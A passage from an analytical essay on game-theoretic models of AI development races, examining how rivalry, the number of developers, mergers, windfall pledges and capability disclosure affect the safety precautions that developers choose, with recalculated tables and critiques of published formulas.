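Enmity appears only in the second term, the extra benefit the careful choice brings by letting the rival win more often. Higher enmity shrinks that term or leaves it at zero. So a developer that prefers the less careful choice at one degree of enmity also prefers it at any higher degree, and its best response never becomes more careful as enmity rises.

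The comparison holds whether the chance of winning jumps or changes smoothly, and even if the developer's payoff has several peaks. It also holds when a developer doesn't know its rival's capability, because it holds for every capability the rival might have and therefore on average, whatever the distribution. But it depends on the assumption that safety reduces performance. If safer systems were more likely to win, for example because customers trusted them more, a developer would choose full safety however strong its enmity.

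This proof covers one developer facing a rival whose safety is fixed. If each developer wants to be less careful when its rival is less careful, the conclusion also holds for the safest and the least safe equilibrium, as in the example of the two shops choosing their closing times.

In a logistic contest, developers' safety cuts do reinforce each other. When a rival cuts its safety, losing to it becomes less attractive, which raises the right-hand side of the inequality. The rival also becomes more likely to win. A cut of 0.01 in safety raises a developer's chance of winning by about m × (1 − p) percent of its current value, so a developer that is further behind gains a larger percentage from the same cut. Both changes favour cutting safety. The ratio form has the same property. Emery-Xu and colleagues find a similar reaction in a version of their race where some states mind disasters less,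 with a cautious state choosing less safety against a less cautious rival.

When two equally capable rivals compete in a logistic contest, each responds to a small cut in the other's safety with a cut 1 − e/2 times as large, where e is enmity. At an enmity of 0.9, if one developer cuts safety by 0.010, the other cuts it by about 0.0055, the first then cuts by about another 0.003, and so on. This resembles the ratchet that Armstrong and colleagues describe, in which developers reach equilibrium through a series of small reductions. Here the cuts shrink and stop while safety is still well above zero. But the developers' reactions to each other still account for about 55% of the fall in safety when enmity rises slightly from 0.9.

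When luck occasionally produces enormous leaps, a change in one developer's safety may not move the other's in the same direction. A developer far behind then keeps a small chance of winning that hardly depends on its own safety, so it has little reason to cut safety. If the leader becomes more careful and the gap closes, the laggard's own speed starts to matter, and it may cut its safety to catch up. In such a race, more enmity still lowers the safety each developer would choose in response to a given level of safety by its rival, but it might not lower both developers' safety in equilibrium.

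### Equal rivals in different contests

Two equally capable rivals who know each other's capability are the hardest case for safety under the cliff, and they are also the easiest to compare across contests. Let g be how much a developer's chance of winning rises for each unit of safety it gives up. Each wins half the time, so a tiny cut ε costs ε/2 and gains ε × g × es. Setting these equal gives

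s = 1/(2eg).

Under the logistic form, g is m/4 when the rivals' scores are equal, so s = 2/(me), as in the continuous version of the careful-or-hasty game. Under the ratio form with exponent r, performance x − s must be positive and g is r/[4(x − s)], so s = 2x/(2 + re). Both values of s are capped at 1, and the ratio formula gives a true maximum for the same reason as the logistic one. Under the cliff form, g is infinite at equal scores, so safety is zero.

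Armstrong's case with two developers who know nothing about capabilities fits the same formula, with g = 1/μ. This ignorance smooths the contest as luck does, which the forum post also notes. When μ = 1, the case has the same effect on safety as a logistic contest between equal rivals with m = 4.

The table shows equilibrium safety at two levels of enmity, with x = 1 in the ratio form.

| Contest | e = 0.9 | e = 0.3 |
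|---|---|---|
| Highest score always wins | 0 | 0 |
| Logistic, m = 20 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Logistic, m = 6 | 0.37 | 1 |
| Logistic, m = 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Ratio, r = 2 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Ratio, r = 1 | 0.69 | 0.87 |

In every row, lower enmity either raises safety or leaves it unchanged, so the direction of the effect survives a change of contest. The collapse to zero safety does not, although safety still approaches zero as m grows, and is 0.01 when m is 200 and enmity is 0.9. How close a real race comes to zero safety depends on how decisive the race is. If one developer leads by 0.1, a tenth of the performance a developer gives up for full safety, it wins 55%, 65% and 88% of the time with m at 2, 6 and 20. Nobody has measured which of these values is closest to the AI industry.

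The contests also give different results for mild enmity. As with the fully safe rivals considered earlier, full safety survives some enmity in the logistic form but none in the ratio form with x = 1. The ratio result, however, depends on a fully safe developer having no performance left. With x = 2 some performance remains, and both ratio contests in the table give full safety at enmity of 0.9. Whether a small amount of rivalry is harmless therefore depends on the contest function and on how much of its performance a developer loses by being fully safe.

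The logistic form still has a safe range when rivals differ in capability or don't know each other's capabilities. Giving up 1% of full safety never raises a developer's chance of winning by more than about m percent of its current value. By the post's inequality, if e × m is at most 1, no developer gains by cutting safety below 1 when its rivals are fully safe, whatever the distribution of capabilities. For the uniform distribution, Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that the symmetric equilibrium is unique, so under the same condition everyone is fully safe.

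Developers who hardly minded losing still took risks because the model assumed that whoever was ahead always won. With enmity at 0.01 and each developer knowing only its own capability, that assumption gave a 34% risk. If the chance of winning is instead a logistic function of the lead, the risk is zero for any steepness m up to 100. At m = 100, a lead of 0.1 wins more than 99.99% of the time, so even a tiny amount of luck removes the whole risk.

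### What lowers enmity

In these models, e can be high because two states are already hostile or because the technology would change the balance of power, as Emery-Xu and colleagues note. They think the United States would have taken fewer risks with the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Germany, and that even bitter rivals are unlikely to cut many corners to build a slightly better fighter jet. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models two countries choosing between a race and a moratorium, gives the loser of a safe race 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. W is mathematically the same as e, but it is named for the prize rather than the relationship between the players. A policymaker might want to keep the two apart, because trust-building might reduce hostility, while sharing the prize makes losing less harmful even between companies that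 dislike each other.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* analyses a scheme of the second kind. Developers promise that the winner will give a share τ of any enormous profits to good causes. Each developer considers that use of the money d times as bad as a disaster, where d is less than 1. Adding the pledge to the Armstrong model has the same effect on safety as multiplying enmity by (1 − τ)/(1 − τd). If the pledge is half the profits and d is 0.4, this is equivalent to reducing enmity from 0.9 to 0.56.

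With the cliff, the pledge has no effect in the closest races, because equal rivals choose zero safety with or without it. If one developer leads by 0.3, the pledge raises that developer's safety from 0.33 to 0.53. In a logistic contest with m at 6, it raises even equal rivals' safety, from 0.37 to 0.59. A modeller who used the cliff and looked only at equal rivals would wrongly conclude that the pledge never works.

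It is less certain that developers would agree to such a pledge. With two developers, μ at 2 and enmity at 0.5, *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* finds that both gain from pledging all their windfall profits if d is at most about 0.4. It attributes this to the strong effect of enmity on safety in the Armstrong model. For equal rivals in a logistic contest with the same enmity, the limit on d is 0.85 when m is 20, 0.5 when m is 6 and 0.25 when m is 2. Developers in a less decisive race are already fairly safe, so they get less in return for giving up their profits. The original analysis likewise finds that developers have most reason to join when the race is most dangerous.

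### A race that lasts

In the models so far, each developer chooses its level of safety once. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states that gradually learn about a dangerous technology, moving up through three levels of knowledge by chance. In each period, each state decides whether to deploy the technology or wait, and a state that deploys chooses how powerful a version to use. More powerful versions are more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster. A state at the highest level of knowledge can deploy without risk. A disaster gives both states a payoff of −1, winning gives 0 and losing gives −e, so enmity (e) has the same meaning as before.

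Most features of this race can raise or lower the risk of disaster, depending on the others. Better safety technology, for instance, can lead states to deploy versions they would otherwise have held back. Enmity is the exception, since Stafford and colleagues find that higher enmity makes disaster more likely whenever it has any effect.

As in the logistic contest, mild enmity can be harmless. For some ranges of the other parameters, neither state deploys before mastering the technology if enmity (e) times a measure of the least powerful version's performance is at most twice the risk of deploying a version one level below what a state could manage. With that risk at 1% and performance at 0.5, enmity up to 0.04 causes no disasters. The limit is low because waiting gives the rival time to win.

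The agreement between this model and the one-shot races is stronger evidence than agreement between two contest functions, because it does not depend on the x − s formula, uniform capabilities or a single choice of safety. The models still share the assumptions that caution reduces the chance of winning and that a disaster hurts both sides. Stafford and colleagues also consider only the safest equilibrium when there are several. Real states might fail to coordinate on it, and the gap between the safest and most dangerous equilibria is widest when the temptation to trade safety for performance is moderate.

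## Do more rivals mean more danger?

Armstrong and colleagues think that developers may be more tempted to cut corners when they have more rivals, and say that the most helpful way to change the number of developers is to encourage groups to merge. In most race models, extra rivals increase the danger, but the size of the increase varies from model to model, and the Armstrong model contains an exception.

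### Two answers from one model

In the Armstrong model, the effect of extra developers depends on what they know about each other. The table applies the formulas from the previous section with enmity at 0.5 and μ at 6, a value of μ at which ability matters much more than risk-taking.

| Developers | Risk if they know nothing | Risk if each knows its own capability | Risk if they know every capability |
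|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 2.1% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0% | 0.5% | 18.7% |
| 10 | 0% | 3.8% | 32.8% |
| 20 | 40% | 45.6% | 52.0% |

When developers know everyone's capabilities, the leader is more careful the larger its lead. At this level of enmity, it chooses full safety if it leads by at least 0.5. With more developers, the top two tend to be closer in capability, so the chance of a lead below 0.5 rises from 16% with two developers to 35% with five.

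When each developer knows only its own capability, adding rivals has two opposite effects. Developers of any given capability become less careful. With two developers, a capability of 1.5 is enough for full safety, but with five it takes 3. However, the most capable developer always wins, and the best of five is likely to be more capable than the best of two. Despite the higher threshold, the chance that the winner falls below it drops from 6.3% to 3.1%. Winners below the threshold also tend to be closer to it, so their average risk is one in six instead of one in three. Armstrong and colleagues explain the exception similarly: only developers with low capability take risks, and one of them is less likely to win when there are more developers.

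The improvement stops at five developers, the safest number at these settings, and the risk with ten is higher than with two. With ten, the threshold for full safety is 5.5, and the best developer falls short of it 42% of the time. The exception also needs a high μ. If μ is below about 3.8, five developers are more dangerous than two even when each knows only its own capability. Armstrong and colleagues do not recommend splitting developers up to exploit the exception, because they think it would help only in very specific situations and the new teams would somehow have to forget each other's capabilities.

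### How much an extra rival matters

The size of the effect depends heavily on the contest, as some further calculations made here show. Suppose n equally capable developers know that they are equal and compete in a logistic contest. If one of them cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by εm(n − 1)/n², and each extra win is worth es to it. The cut costs it ε/n, as in the earlier derivations. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives

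s = n/[me(n − 1)],

or full safety if this exceeds 1. This is a true maximum for the same reason as in the two-developer case, where the formula gives 2/(me). With an unlimited number of developers it gives 1/(me). Extra rivals can therefore halve safety at most. The ratio form has the same limit. But in the Armstrong model with no information, safety is μ/(en), which falls towards zero as developers are added.

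The difference comes from how closely the best developers bunch together. A tiny cut ε in safety changes the result only if the developer would have come second, just behind the leader. Let h be the chance that the leader's margin is smaller than some tiny amount, divided by that amount. Each developer is equally likely to be the runner-up, so the cut gains εhes/n and loses ε/n. Setting these equal gives s = 1/(eh). In the Armstrong model, capability cannot exceed μ, so as the number of developers grows, the best ones bunch together just below μ and h grows without limit.

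An exponential distribution has no upper limit on capability. Higher capabilities are steadily rarer, and the average gap between the best developer and the runner-up is the same however many developers there are. The table shows equilibrium safety with enmity at 0.9. In the uniform and exponential rows, developers don't know anyone's capability, including their own, and the average capability is 0.5.

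| Source of uncertainty | 2 developers | 5 developers | 20 developers | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform capability, μ = 1 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Logistic contest, m = 4 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Exponential capability | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

The three rows agree exactly for two developers, so a modeller who studied only two could not tell them apart. Extra rivals lower safety or leave it unchanged whenever the density is log-concave, meaning its logarithm never curves upwards. Many distributions meet this condition, including the bell curve and all three cases in the table. Some other distributions occasionally produce enormous leaps in capability. For these, s = 1/(eh) can rise with the number of developers, but it may no longer describe an equilibrium, because a developer might do better by choosing full safety and hoping for a leap.

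### Dividing resources or adding them

A new developer might bring its own chips and staff, or take them from existing developers. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model the second case in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. Firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at or above human level. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed makes a firm more likely to build AGI first, while putting more into safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows the firm down. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, a larger share of the pool goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

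The ratio form roughly separates the effect of the number of firms from the effect of each firm's resources. Let x be a firm's resources, in units where a fully safe system requires 1, and suppose the firm spends on speed whatever it doesn't spend on safety. With exponent r, equilibrium safety is nx/[n + re(n − 1)], capped at 1. The table compares this with a logistic contest, where no firm can spend more on safety than it has. Enmity is 0.9, r is 1 and m is 4.

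| Firms and resources | Safety, ratio form | Safety, logistic form |
|---|---|---|
| Two firms with 1 each | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Five firms with 1 each | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| Five firms with 0.4 each | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Two firms with 0.4 each | 0.28 | 0.40 |

With a ratio contest function, adding three firms with their own resources lowers safety by about a sixth, but dividing the original resources among five firms lowers it by two-thirds, mainly because each firm has less. With a logistic contest function, five firms choose the same level of safety whether they have 1 or 0.4 units of resources each, because the benefit of a little more speed depends only on the gap between rivals. Dividing the same resources among more firms lowers safety with both functions, but having less per firm adds to the harm only with the ratio function.

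In both of these contests, giving every firm more resources raises safety or leaves it unchanged. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that it can also lower safety. In their model, achieving AGI has a positive expected payoff for the firm that does it if the number of firms is below a critical market size. Above that size, the expected payoff is negative, but the firms race anyway.

Some invented numbers show how this is possible. Suppose a safe success is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the others, a catastrophe is worth −200 to every firm, and each firm's system has a 40% chance of causing one. Winning is then worth 60 − 80 = −20 on average. Losing is worth −80, because a catastrophe harms the losers too. Every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, since each would then get 0, but each would rather win than let a rival win. Dziuda gives this explanation in an article from UChicago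 Harris (2026), the policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work. Bueno de Mesquita adds that firms in this position may support regulation out of self-interest, because a rule that binds everyone reduces the pressure to keep up.

In their model, extra resources for each firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the risk of catastrophe once it arrives depends on the number of firms. They increase that risk when the market is above the critical size, but can reduce it in a smaller market because the firms spend more on safety as well as speed. A limit on each company's computing power could therefore reduce the risk in a crowded industry and increase it in a concentrated one. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. To apply this advice, a government would need to know whether the industry is above or below the critical size, which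 depends on how much firms expect to gain from AGI and lose in a catastrophe.

### When every developer adds its own danger

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* studies the other kind of entry, in which each new lab brings its own computing power. Each lab chooses how much of that power to spend on capability research. Spending more brings the lab's most advanced system sooner but leaves less time to learn how to make it safe. The labs compete for a commercial prize in a logistic contest based on when their systems arrive, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of every lab.

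| Labs | Share of computing power spent on capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 75% |
| 4 or 5 | 95% (the maximum) | 81% |

The three-lab figures are inputs, because the paper sets the contest's sensitivity so that three labs spend 50% and takes the 75% from a published scenario. Only the differences between rows are results, and they depend on the assumption that the total danger at a given pace of research is the same for any number of labs. Under that assumption, each lab in a larger industry is responsible for a smaller share of the danger, so it has less reason to slow down.

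The paper also models the alternative, in which each lab adds a fixed amount of danger at a given pace. The pressure to race then peaks at three labs. With more than three, each lab has a smaller chance of winning the prize, so the rest of its business is a larger share of what it would lose in a catastrophe. With the paper's numbers, each lab has exactly the same incentive to race when there are five labs as when there are two, so it does the same amount of research. But the five labs together produce two and a half times as much cumulative danger. Total risk rises with each added lab in the calibrated cases of one to five labs, although the paper notes that this is a numerical finding and not a general theorem.

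In the Armstrong model, only the winner's system can cause a disaster, so the model leaves out the risk that each additional system adds. If every developer deploys and the systems fail independently, two systems that each have a 10% chance of causing a disaster create a 19% chance of at least one. Five systems at 5% each create a 23% chance, even though each developer's risk is half as large. So knowing how careful each developer becomes may not be enough to tell whether the world is safer.

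### What this means for mergers

A merger reduces the number of firms but need not reduce their total resources, so it resembles the fixed-pool case in reverse. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues list consolidation among the policies that can improve welfare, but only in some environments. In the ratio-form example above, merging five firms with 0.4 each into two with 1 each raises safety from 0.23 to 0.69. If the merged firms kept only 0.4 each, safety would rise only to 0.28. Most of the benefit therefore comes from pooling resources, and would be lost if the merger led to large cuts in staff and computing power. In the logistic form, the same merger raises safety from 0.35 to 0.56, but only to 0.40 if the merged firms keep 0.4 each, because that is the most their resources allow.

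The effect of a merger also depends on which developers merge. Take three developers with capabilities of 4.0, 3.8 and 3.0 in the Armstrong model, where everyone knows these numbers and enmity is 0.5. The leader is ahead by 0.2, so its safety is 0.4. If the top two merge and keep the better capability, the lead grows to 1.0 and the merged developer can adopt full safety. If the second and third merge instead and reach a capability of 3.95, the lead shrinks to 0.05 and the leader's safety falls to 0.1, so the race becomes more dangerous even though there are fewer rivals.

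In the main version of the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, merging three labs into two lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 53%, while a rule that set the same pace for all three would lower it to 6%. By the paper's formula, a single lab would choose that pace too, so a common rule can reduce the risk as much as a monopoly would and still leave three firms in the market. The rule would need enforcement, since each lab could gain by secretly speeding up. It would also raise questions under competition law, and the paper distinguishes agreements about the pace of research from agreements about prices.

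Mergers may not keep the number of developers down for long. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that training the world's best model is very expensive but matching it six months later is cheap. They also argue that established firms have lost another advantage, because user data is no longer central to improving AI systems. Whether a firm six months behind counts as a rival depends on how much a lead improves the odds of winning, which models call contest sensitivity. With the value used in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, such a firm would still win the prize 39% of the time against a single leader. If a lead mattered more, a government could largely ignore the firm.

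Vipra and Korinek (2024) expect the market for the most capable AI models to become concentrated on its own, because large developers benefit from economies of scale and scope. They expect intense competition only among less advanced models. They also want regulation to prevent systemic risks from concentration. The race models leave out these risks because they don't include customers who depend on the surviving firms. If Vipra and Korinek are right about the market, encouraging mergers at the frontier could add to these risks while removing few rivals that would have lasted.

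Adding a rival can make a race safer if the newcomer is careful. UChicago Harris reports that, in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a government-backed project that put safety before speed could improve outcomes, partly because private firms would become more cautious in response. The logistic contest gives a similar result. With m at 6 and enmity at 0.6, two equal developers each choose a safety level of 0.56, so the risk is 44%. A third developer like them would raise the risk to 58%. But if the third is a public project that always chooses full safety and is still capable enough to win a third of the time, the private developers stay at 0.56 and the risk falls to 29%. They do not cut their safety, because losing to the public project is less bad for them than losing to each other. To win that often, the project would need a capability about 0.44 higher than theirs, which is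 nearly half of what a developer gives up for full safety.

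## Is it dangerous for rivals to know each other's capabilities?

The model by Armstrong and colleagues is best known for the conclusion that the danger grows as AI developers learn more about each other's capabilities, and even about their own. The researchers call this an information hazard, Bostrom's term for a risk that comes from spreading true information. Their result suggests that a government could increase the danger if it tried to make developers more careful by requiring them to publish what their systems can do.

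The claim is that a race is safest when no developer knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that when enmity is high, public information (everyone knows every capability) is more dangerous than private information (each developer knows only its own).

### Openness and secrecy in the original model

The second part has exceptions even in the original model, as Armstrong and colleagues point out. With two developers and both enmity and μ at 0.5, the risk of disaster is 78% with private information and 67% with public information. For each level of enmity, their formulas imply a value of μ above which openness becomes the more dangerous of the two. These thresholds are calculated here for two developers:

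| Enmity | Openness is riskier if μ is above |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.07 |
| 0.3 | 1.98 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 |
| 0.7 | 1.59 |
| 0.9 | 1.44 |
| 1 | 1.00 |

The threshold exists because public information is dangerous when the two developers are close in capability, while private information is dangerous when both are weak. As μ rises, the chance that both are weak falls much faster than the chance that they are close. With enmity at 0.9 and μ at 4, the risk is 8% with private information and 21% with public information. Doubling μ cuts the private-information risk to a quarter but only roughly halves the public-information risk.

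Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging developers to share information when μ and enmity are both low, and to keep it private when either is higher. They add that secrecy can make it harder to build trust. Nobody has measured μ or enmity, so it is hard to know which advice applies.

### Adding luck to the race

The model by Emery-Xu and colleagues is the fullest test of these conclusions. It replaces certain victory for the leader with a logistic contest. In a forum summary, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager illustrate the role of luck with the race for the atomic bomb. Like Enrico Fermi, Soviet scientists had discovered that graphite could slow neutrons, but they failed to apply the discovery to their nuclear programme.

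Emery-Xu and colleagues find that disclosure can lead rivals to compete less if they learn that they are far apart, or to cut safety drastically if they learn that they are close. In their model, which effect is stronger depends on how decisive the race is. In the case they plot, where μ is 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, public information is riskier than private information only when m is above 6.

Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that disclosure helps early in a technology's development, when progress is uncertain, and is harmful near the end. They explain that close rivals have the most to gain from a small cut in safety when the race is decisive. That gain shrinks quickly as luck starts to matter more, so rivals who know they are close become much more careful. Developers who don't know how close they are respond less to the same change.

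In the case Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, if the leader always wins, the original formulas give a risk of about 49.5% with either public or private information, because μ = 1.44 is almost exactly the threshold for an enmity (e) of 0.9. They print a different condition for this limit, in which public information is riskier only if μ is above [(1 + e)³ + e²]/(3e), or 2.84 here. The original formulas give a square instead of the cube, and even the corrected expression applies only when μ is at least 1 + e. The printed condition looks like a slip in an explanatory passage, and it doesn't affect the plotted curves.

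### A problem with the crossover

The formula for private information has a more serious problem. If all developers have the same capability, there is nothing to disclose, so the three states of knowledge should lead to the same level of safety. As μ shrinks to zero, with enmity at 1 and m at 4, the equations of Emery-Xu and colleagues for no information and for public information both give a safety level of 0.5, but their formula for private information gives 0.35.

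*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager 2022), an earlier draft of the published article, contains a proof that shows where the difference comes from. The model adds luck to performance after developers have chosen their safety levels. The proof adds luck to capability instead, and treats each developer's safety as if it depended on both. More capable developers give up more performance for safety, which narrows the real differences in capability, and the proof shrinks the effect of luck in the same way. A small cut in safety then seems to improve the chance of winning by more than it would in the model as described. The published article uses the same formula.

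The table compares the draft's figures for private information with a numerical solution of the model as described, calculated here. The no-information column is also calculated here, and the public column uses the draft's figures for finite m, which the same method reproduces. Enmity is 0.9 and μ is 1.44. (The draft gives enmity as 0.2 beside these figures, but they only fit 0.9.)

| Decisiveness | No information | Private, draft | Private, recalculated | Public |
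|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = 4 | 0% | 36% | 23% | 31% |
| m = 7 | 7% | 45% | 38% | 47% |
| Leader always wins | 20% | 49% | 49% | 49% |

In the recalculated version, private information is safer at both values of m, so the crossover at 6 disappears. More luck reduces the danger whatever the rivals know, but it does not make openness safer than secrecy.

For example, suppose m is 4 and two developers have capabilities of 1.05 and 0.40. If each knows only its own capability, they choose safety levels of about 0.86 and 0.53. If they learn each other's, the leader raises its safety only to 0.88, while the laggard cuts its own to 0.44. That cut would be harmless in the original model, where the laggard never wins, but in this model the laggard wins 30% of the time.

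Disclosure also does harm when the developers are equally capable. Two developers of average capability each choose a safety level of about 0.68 if they don't know each other's capability, and 0.56 if they do. Disclosure helps in some pairings. For example, a developer with a capability of 0.84 raises its safety level from 0.74 to 0.93 when it learns that its rival's capability is only 0.12. But on average, disclosure does more harm than good at these settings.

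Luck can also remove the safety advantage that public information has in the original model when enmity and μ are low. When both are 0.5 and the leader always wins, the risk is 11 percentage points lower with public information than with private information. At the same values but with m at 8, the risk is about 43% with public information and 41% with private information.

These are only a few settings, and a wider search might find some where luck favours openness. The ranking of openness and secrecy is not robust, since it changes with μ, with enmity and, in this last example, with decisiveness. But the advice to disclose capabilities while progress is uncertain loses its main support in this model. If the race is uncertain enough, disclosure makes no difference to safety, because everyone chooses full safety whatever they know.

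### Why ignorance is safest

The first part of the original claim holds up better. Emery-Xu and colleagues state that a race in which nobody knows any capability is always at least as safe as one with private information. Their proof for races with luck relies on the formula questioned above, but the recalculated table gives the same ranking by a wide margin.

In the original model, even the most capable developer possible chooses a safety level of only μ/(1 + e) when information is private. Two developers who know nothing about capabilities both choose μ/(2e), which is at least as high because enmity, e, is never above 1.

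Knowledge increases the danger by bringing the developers' performances closer together. Developers who know nothing about capabilities, including their own, all give up the same amount of performance for safety, so their performances differ by as much as their capabilities do. Once they know their own capabilities, the stronger ones give up more. With enmity at 0.9 and the leader certain to win, this reduces the range of possible performances by more than half. A small cut in safety is then more likely to put a developer ahead of a rival.

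In the original model, public information is also riskier than no information. For races with luck, the draft by Emery and colleagues supports this comparison with plots at extreme values of enmity and μ. The plots all agree, but they are weaker evidence than a proof.

It is less clear how anyone could use this result. Emery-Xu and colleagues regard complete ignorance as a lower limit, because real states have at least some idea of how to build a new technology. Taken literally, the model implies that a developer should avoid measuring its own systems. But the model assumes that developers already know how much safety they gain for each bit of performance they give up. A real developer may need to test what its system can do to find out how dangerous it is, and the model leaves out that benefit of testing.

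### The historical cases

Emery-Xu and colleagues use four Cold War cases to illustrate the effects of information. They sort the cases by whether capabilities were public and by how far behind a capable leader the laggard was, or believed it was. The table gives their judgement of how much risk the laggard took in each case.

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Private information** | South African nuclear weapons: low | Intercontinental missiles: high |
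| **Public information** | Space race: high | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low |

In the missile case, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds by 1959, and the United States hurried to catch up. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 missiles, while it had 40 itself. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented a dangerous race. But by their own figures, the United States built more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so most of the build-up came after it knew it was ahead.

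The case does show that an announcement differs from what the model calls public information. In the model, everyone knows the true capabilities, whereas Khrushchev was bluffing. Emery-Xu and colleagues do not model what states would choose to reveal and leave that question for later work.

The space race fits the prediction that close rivals speed up when they learn they are close. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States gave its own satellite project new priority and launched a satellite four months later. That is evidence of haste, but the model is about the risk of a disaster that harms everyone. Emery-Xu and colleagues accept that the space race probably carried less risk than many other technology races.

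South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and did not set off an arms race. But it is an odd example of a small gap in capabilities, because the superpowers it was hiding from had far larger arsenals. South Africa also had reasons for secrecy that the model leaves out, such as the threat of isolation or retaliation.

Most states that could build nuclear weapons have not done so, and Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute this partly to the known size of the gap. They also mention that members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty receive civilian nuclear technology and that a weapons programme risks retaliation. Either incentive could explain the restraint without the model.

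The model predicts that a developer that is behind will show restraint only in some conditions. With enmity at 0.9 and m at 4, a developer that knows it is 0.65 behind chooses a safety level of 0.44, compared with 0.56 if it were level. With enmity at 0.5 and m at 8, a developer that knows it is 0.49 behind chooses 0.63, compared with 0.50 if it were level. The less hostile developer is more careful when behind because it would rather let the leader win safely than win dangerously itself. This fits Emery-Xu and colleagues' observation that North Korea, a weak state with bitter enemies, was an exception.

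They use the atomic bomb to illustrate decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more certain that a bomb was possible. Spending on the project rose sharply, and the share that went to safety began to fall. But the United States had also entered the war in December 1941, so enmity rose at about the same time as decisiveness, and this case alone cannot separate their effects on safety.

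Emery-Xu and colleagues call these cases illustrations, which seems right, because there is only one case for each combination, nobody measured the risk, and several cases have other explanations. The forum summary adds a more recent example: leading AI companies published their capabilities while still investing in safety, contrary to the original model. Luck in the race would explain this, but so would low enmity.

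### When the loser's safety matters too

When Emery-Xu and colleagues let a losing developer contribute to a disaster, overall safety becomes a weighted average of the winner's safety level, with weight γ, and the loser's, with weight 1 − γ. Only the winner's level matters when γ is 1, as before, and both count equally when γ is 0.5.

Suppose neither of two developers knows its own capability or the other's, so each has an even chance of winning. A little more safety is now worth γ instead of 1 to a developer if it wins, and (1 − γ)(1 − e) instead of nothing if it loses, because it values a rival's safe success at only 1 − e. The sum is 1 − e(1 − γ), which is less than 1 whenever there is enmity and the loser's safety matters. The incentive to cut safety is unchanged, because winning is still better than losing by the same amount. Safety therefore falls by a fraction e(1 − γ), unless it was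 high enough to stay at its ceiling of 1.

The same calculation applies to equal rivals who know they are equal. With m at 4 and enmity at 0.9, giving both developers equal weight raises the risk from 44% to 69%. With m at 10 and enmity at 0.3, the risk rises only from 33% to 43%.

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare this to free-riding on a public good, such as cuts in carbon emissions, where each country pays the full cost of its own cuts but gets only part of the benefit. A developer's caution likewise benefits its rival as well as itself. The more the developer dislikes its rival, the less it values the rival's share of the benefit, so the effect grows with enmity and disappears without it.

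The case of public information had to be simulated. With enmity at 0.9, μ at 1.44 and m at 5 or 10, the risk rises steadily as the loser's weight increases from zero to a half. The direction of the effect therefore does not depend on the disputed formula. The further claim that moderately capable developers become the most reckless comes from an extended version of that formula, so it is less secure. That claim matters for policy because the forum summary suggests shifting attention from weak developers to capable ones if losers can cause disasters.

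A weighted average also leaves out the danger that each additional system adds, so the model captures the weaker incentive to be careful but probably understates the total risk when losers deploy.

### Knowing whether a rival is holding back

In all these models, developers choose their safety once, so information can only change how hard they compete. If developers can respond to each other over time, they can also use information to check whether a rival is keeping to a slower pace.

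In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that continually choose how fast to advance while safety research progresses at a fixed rate. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits. For intermediate levels of that risk, the model has one equilibrium in which both firms race and another in which both restrain themselves. Restraint works partly because a firm that pulls ahead can expect its rival to respond.

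They then assume that each firm deploys a system a fixed time after developing it, and that its progress stays hidden until then. A firm that abandons restraint can now build up a lead before its rival notices, and a longer delay allows a bigger lead. Openness about internal capabilities therefore makes restraint easier to sustain. This version assumes that a system creates no risk before deployment, so it leaves out accidents during internal use.

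This result is compatible with the one-shot models because openness has a different effect in each. Learning that a rival is close can make a developer cut safety, while seeing that the rival has not sped up can make it willing to wait. A disclosure rule might have both effects. An inspector who confirmed that each firm was keeping to an agreed pace, without publishing the exact gap between them, might provide some of the second effect with less of the first.

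## Do safety research and a closer contest lower the risk?

Governments fund research into safer AI to make a disaster less likely. Better safety techniques have this effect in some models but not in others. Some governments also try to stay well ahead of a rival, for example by restricting exports of advanced chips, but a race with a clear leader is safer than a close one only in some models.

### Risk compensation without a rival

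When an activity becomes safer, people may take more risks, which cancels some of the gain. This is called risk compensation, or the Peltzman effect, after the economist Sam Peltzman, who argued in 1975 that drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. The forum post *Notes on risk compensation* suggests a possible AI example. Training on human feedback makes models more reliable, so some companies may feel comfortable releasing more capable and perhaps more dangerous ones.

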